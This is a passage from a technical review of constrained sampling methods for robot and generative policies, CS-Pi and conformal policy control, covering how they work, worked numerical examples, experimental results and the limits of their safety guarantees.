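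2. Find the nearest safe action c and its distance δ from the draw. If δ is no larger than a tolerance τ, execute the draw.
3. Otherwise, mix c with fresh Gaussian noise ε to get n·c + (1 − n)·ε, where n = k/(k + δ).
4. Run the unchanged policy from time n to time 1 to get a new draw, and return to step 2. Stop after a fixed number of rounds.

The number n is both a mixing weight and a starting time because the policy was trained on mixtures in these proportions at each time n. A draw far from the safe set gets more noise, so the policy can change it more.

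The parameter k sets the balance between the two older methods, rejection and projection. For a fixed distance δ, n tends to 0 as k tends to 0, and the policy starts from pure noise, which amounts to drawing a new action, as in rejection. As k tends to infinity, n tends to 1. The loop adds no noise and the policy has no time to change c, so the result is the projected action.

In the steering example, if the policy draws 15 degrees right, c is 5 degrees right and δ = 10. With k = 1, n is 1/11 and the policy restarts from 5/11 + (10/11)ε, where positive values are to the right. Because the policy is symmetric, it turns left if this value is negative, which has probability 0.31. With k = 10, the probability of a left turn is below one in a million. The next two draws are then about 6 and 5 degrees right, so the loop ends close to the implausible projected action.

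Each draw in rejection sampling would give a left turn with probability 0.5, so the loop has no advantage in this case. The loop should help most when safe actions are rare and the plausible ones lie near the projection. Bhattacharya and colleagues ran a similar test in two dimensions, with two equally likely groups of actions and an obstacle covering one of them. CS-Pi and rejection each needed about 280 network calls. Of the 241 draws that began in the blocked group, rejection moved 92.5% to the other group, CS-Pi moved 85.9% and projection moved none.

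The gap between the first two figures suggests that CS-Pi only approximates the truncated policy. The theory covers a single round. If rerunning the policy sampled exactly from the right conditional distribution, the new draw would follow the policy's density multiplied by a Gaussian window of width δ/k, centred near c. The policy instead follows a deterministic path from its starting point. Bhattacharya and colleagues also do not prove that the loop converges.

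### Results in simulation and on a robot

They tested CS-Pi on four obstacle tasks:

- *Plane:* a point crosses a plane to a goal, in six scenarios with 200 runs each.
- *Spheres:* a simulated seven-joint arm moves between two poses among 10 or 16 spheres, with 104 and 32 solvable tasks and eight samples per task.
- *Shelf:* the simulated arm takes a cube from a shelf and puts it on a table, with new obstacles in the way. There are 150 tasks in five scenarios.
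- *Real robot:* a Franka arm controlled by the model π0.5 puts an apple on a plate, in two layouts with 10 trials each.

The table shows the percentage of runs that completed the task without a collision.

| Method | Plane | 10 spheres | 16 spheres | Shelf | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained policy | 5.2 | 8.9 | 0.8 | 3.3 | 10 |
| Gradient guidance | 67.2 | 23.6 | 4.7 | 32.0 | 25 |
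| Rejection | 79.4 | 56.7 | 14.1 | 34.7 | Not run |
| Projection | 99.8 | 88.2 | 62.1 | 55.3 | 40 |
| CS-Pi | 99.0 | 99.9 | 91.8 | 81.3 | 55 |

On the shelf, projection rarely collided (6% of runs) but often moved the arm away from the cube as well as the obstacle. It reached the goal in 59% of runs, compared with 85% for CS-Pi. The lead is too large to be due to chance, but 81.3% is probably an overestimate, since four further evaluations with the same k averaged 75.8%. An intermediate k worked best in a sweep with up to 20 rounds, where the success rate rose from 71% at k = 5 to 80% at k = 20 and fell to 69% at k = 100.

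The evidence that CS-Pi's actions are plausible is less clear. Its shelf plans had a higher mean log-likelihood under the policy than the unconstrained policy's own plans (17.96 against 15.02), but a slightly lower median (9.68 against 10.00), so a few very likely plans seem to account for the higher mean. Projection's median was lower still, at 8.45.

Rejection had a limit of 100 redraws on the shelf, and 39% of its runs ended in a collision, presumably because it executed an unsafe draw when it reached the limit. CS-Pi could project its last draw in that situation, and without this option its success rate was 74.0%. A fairer baseline would have been rejection followed by projection, which Hung and colleagues used when they tested ARAM.

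Rejection also needed 8,745 network calls per shelf run, about 32 times as many as the 271 for CS-Pi. These counts exaggerate the difference in speed because they leave out the time CS-Pi spends on projections. A CS-Pi run took 76 seconds, a projection run 49 and an unconstrained run 4.6. If time grows in proportion to network calls, rejection would take about 167 seconds, a little over twice as long as CS-Pi.

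The hardware result is much weaker evidence. CS-Pi succeeded in 11 of 20 trials and projection in 8, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The policy's first draw was safe in 74% of CS-Pi's plans, and rejection might have found a safe plan within a few draws in many of the other cases. The robot experiment had no rejection baseline, so we can't tell how much the loop added.

CS-Pi can also handle a preference, such as keeping the gripper pointing down. In that case, step 2 searches for an action that lowers a penalty while staying close to the sample. In 90 simulated runs, CS-Pi reached the target in roughly the preferred orientation 65.6% of the time, compared with 6.7% for the best gradient guidance. If there is also a hard constraint, CS-Pi applies the preference first and then projects, so the constraint takes precedence.

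### What CS-Pi guarantees

The loop does not guarantee a safe action, because it may reach its limit without finding a safe draw. In the task with 16 spheres, this happened in 47% of cases. CS-Pi can then execute the last draw, which may be unsafe, or project it, which may make it implausible. Without the final projection, the success rate in this task fell from 91.8% to 69.9%.

Bhattacharya and colleagues state that, with the final projection, every executed action is safe, provided that the safe set is not empty and the projection is exact. This overlooks the tolerance in step 2, which can allow accepted actions to violate the constraint slightly. The tolerance was only 0.001 in most tasks, and projecting accepted draws as well would remove these violations.

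Exact projection is a more serious requirement. On the real robot, 4.8% of plans needed the final projection, and the solver still left those plans overlapping the obstacle by a median of 9.7 mm. The arm also stopped about 50 mm short of each commanded position, so even a plan with no overlap could end in a collision. A vision system estimated the obstacles once per run, so the calculated safe set could be wrong from the start. CS-Pi also checks one short plan at a time and can lead the robot to a dead end, like any method whose feasible set does not look ahead.

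### Limiting a new policy relative to a trusted one

CS-Pi needs a description of the safe set. Sometimes nobody can check an action before trying it, for instance whether cells can produce a newly designed protein. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use a trusted policy π₀ instead, one whose average rate of violations is already acceptable. They limit how far a new, optimised policy π₁ may depart from it:

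π_β(a|s) = min(π₁(a|s), β·π₀(a|s)) / ψ,

where ψ rescales the probabilities to sum to one. A small β gives the trusted policy and a large β gives the new one.

Suppose the trusted policy chooses actions A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the new policy chooses them with probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. For each action, take the smaller of the new policy's probability and β times the trusted policy's. With β = 2, these minimums are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. They sum to ψ = 0.5, and dividing them by ψ gives the limited policy's probabilities, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The limited policy chooses C less often than the new policy, but four times as often as the trusted one. This ratio can exceed β because the minimums are divided by ψ.

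Rejection sampling draws from the limited policy without calculating ψ. It can propose an action from the new policy and accept it with probability min(1, β·π₀/π₁). In the example, it always accepts A and B but accepts C only 29% of the time. Half of all proposals are accepted, so an action takes two draws on average. The sampler can also propose from the trusted policy and accept with probability min(1, π₁/(β·π₀)), which takes four draws on average here but fewer when β is small. This method rejects actions for being much more common under the new policy than under the trusted one, rather than testing whether they are allowed, as ARAM's sampler does.

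### Choosing the limit from past violations

To choose β, the method uses records of earlier actions and whether each one broke the constraint. The new policy would choose some of these actions more often, so the method weights each record by the action's probability under π_β divided by its probability under the policies that produced it. It then adds one imaginary action with the worst possible loss and the largest weight anticipated, and rescales the weights to sum to one. Starting from the smallest β, it raises β until the weighted average loss exceeds the user's tolerance α, and keeps the last value that passed. If the imaginary action has a weight of 0.05, the largest possible loss is 1 and α is 0.2, the real records may contribute at most 0.15 to the weighted average loss.

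Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss of the next action is at most

α + max(α, B − α)·ε,

where B is the largest possible loss. Here ε measures the average relative change in the chosen β when one record is replaced by another. With α = 0.2, B = 1 and ε = 0.05, the bound is 0.24. The proof does not need to know how the environment responds to actions, but it assumes that the trusted policy really meets the tolerance and that the kinds of situations the policy faces do not change. It also uses exact weights, which take too long to compute in practice, so the implementation approximates them.

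This guarantee, like the cost limit in a constrained MDP, is much weaker than a per-action one because it covers only an average, here over situations and possible sets of past records. If α is set to zero, no β passes, because the imaginary action always adds some loss. The method then falls back on the trusted policy with whatever violations that policy has, so even α = 0 does not give a hard limit.

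Clipping could rule out an action that the trusted policy never takes, because β times zero is zero. But the theorem requires the trusted and new policies to give positive probability to the same actions, so it does not cover a new policy that would take that action.

### Experiments with conformal policy control

Prinster and colleagues tested the method in three settings where a violation mainly wastes a measurement or makes it less accurate. In the first, a program chose which data points to label to train a prediction model, using data on robot arms, aircraft wing sections and medical spending, with artificial constraints. The method kept violations at the target of 20%, and in some cases the model predicted better than it did without the limit.

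In the second, a small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols in an artificial problem that imitates protein design. Without the limit, more than 80% of its proposals soon became infeasible. With the limit, the best sequences found were slightly better, but only at tolerances above 0.6, which allow most proposals to be infeasible. The third was a two-dimensional search problem with a tolerance of 0.4. The method stayed well below this tolerance, while an existing search algorithm exceeded it at all three settings tested.

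A fourth experiment, on medical question answering, tested a related method that adjusts a threshold instead of a policy. The method removed doubtful claims from a language model's answers. The average share of false claims among the remaining claims stayed at or below the target, for targets between 0.5% and 10%. The method kept at least as many true claims as the two methods it was compared with.
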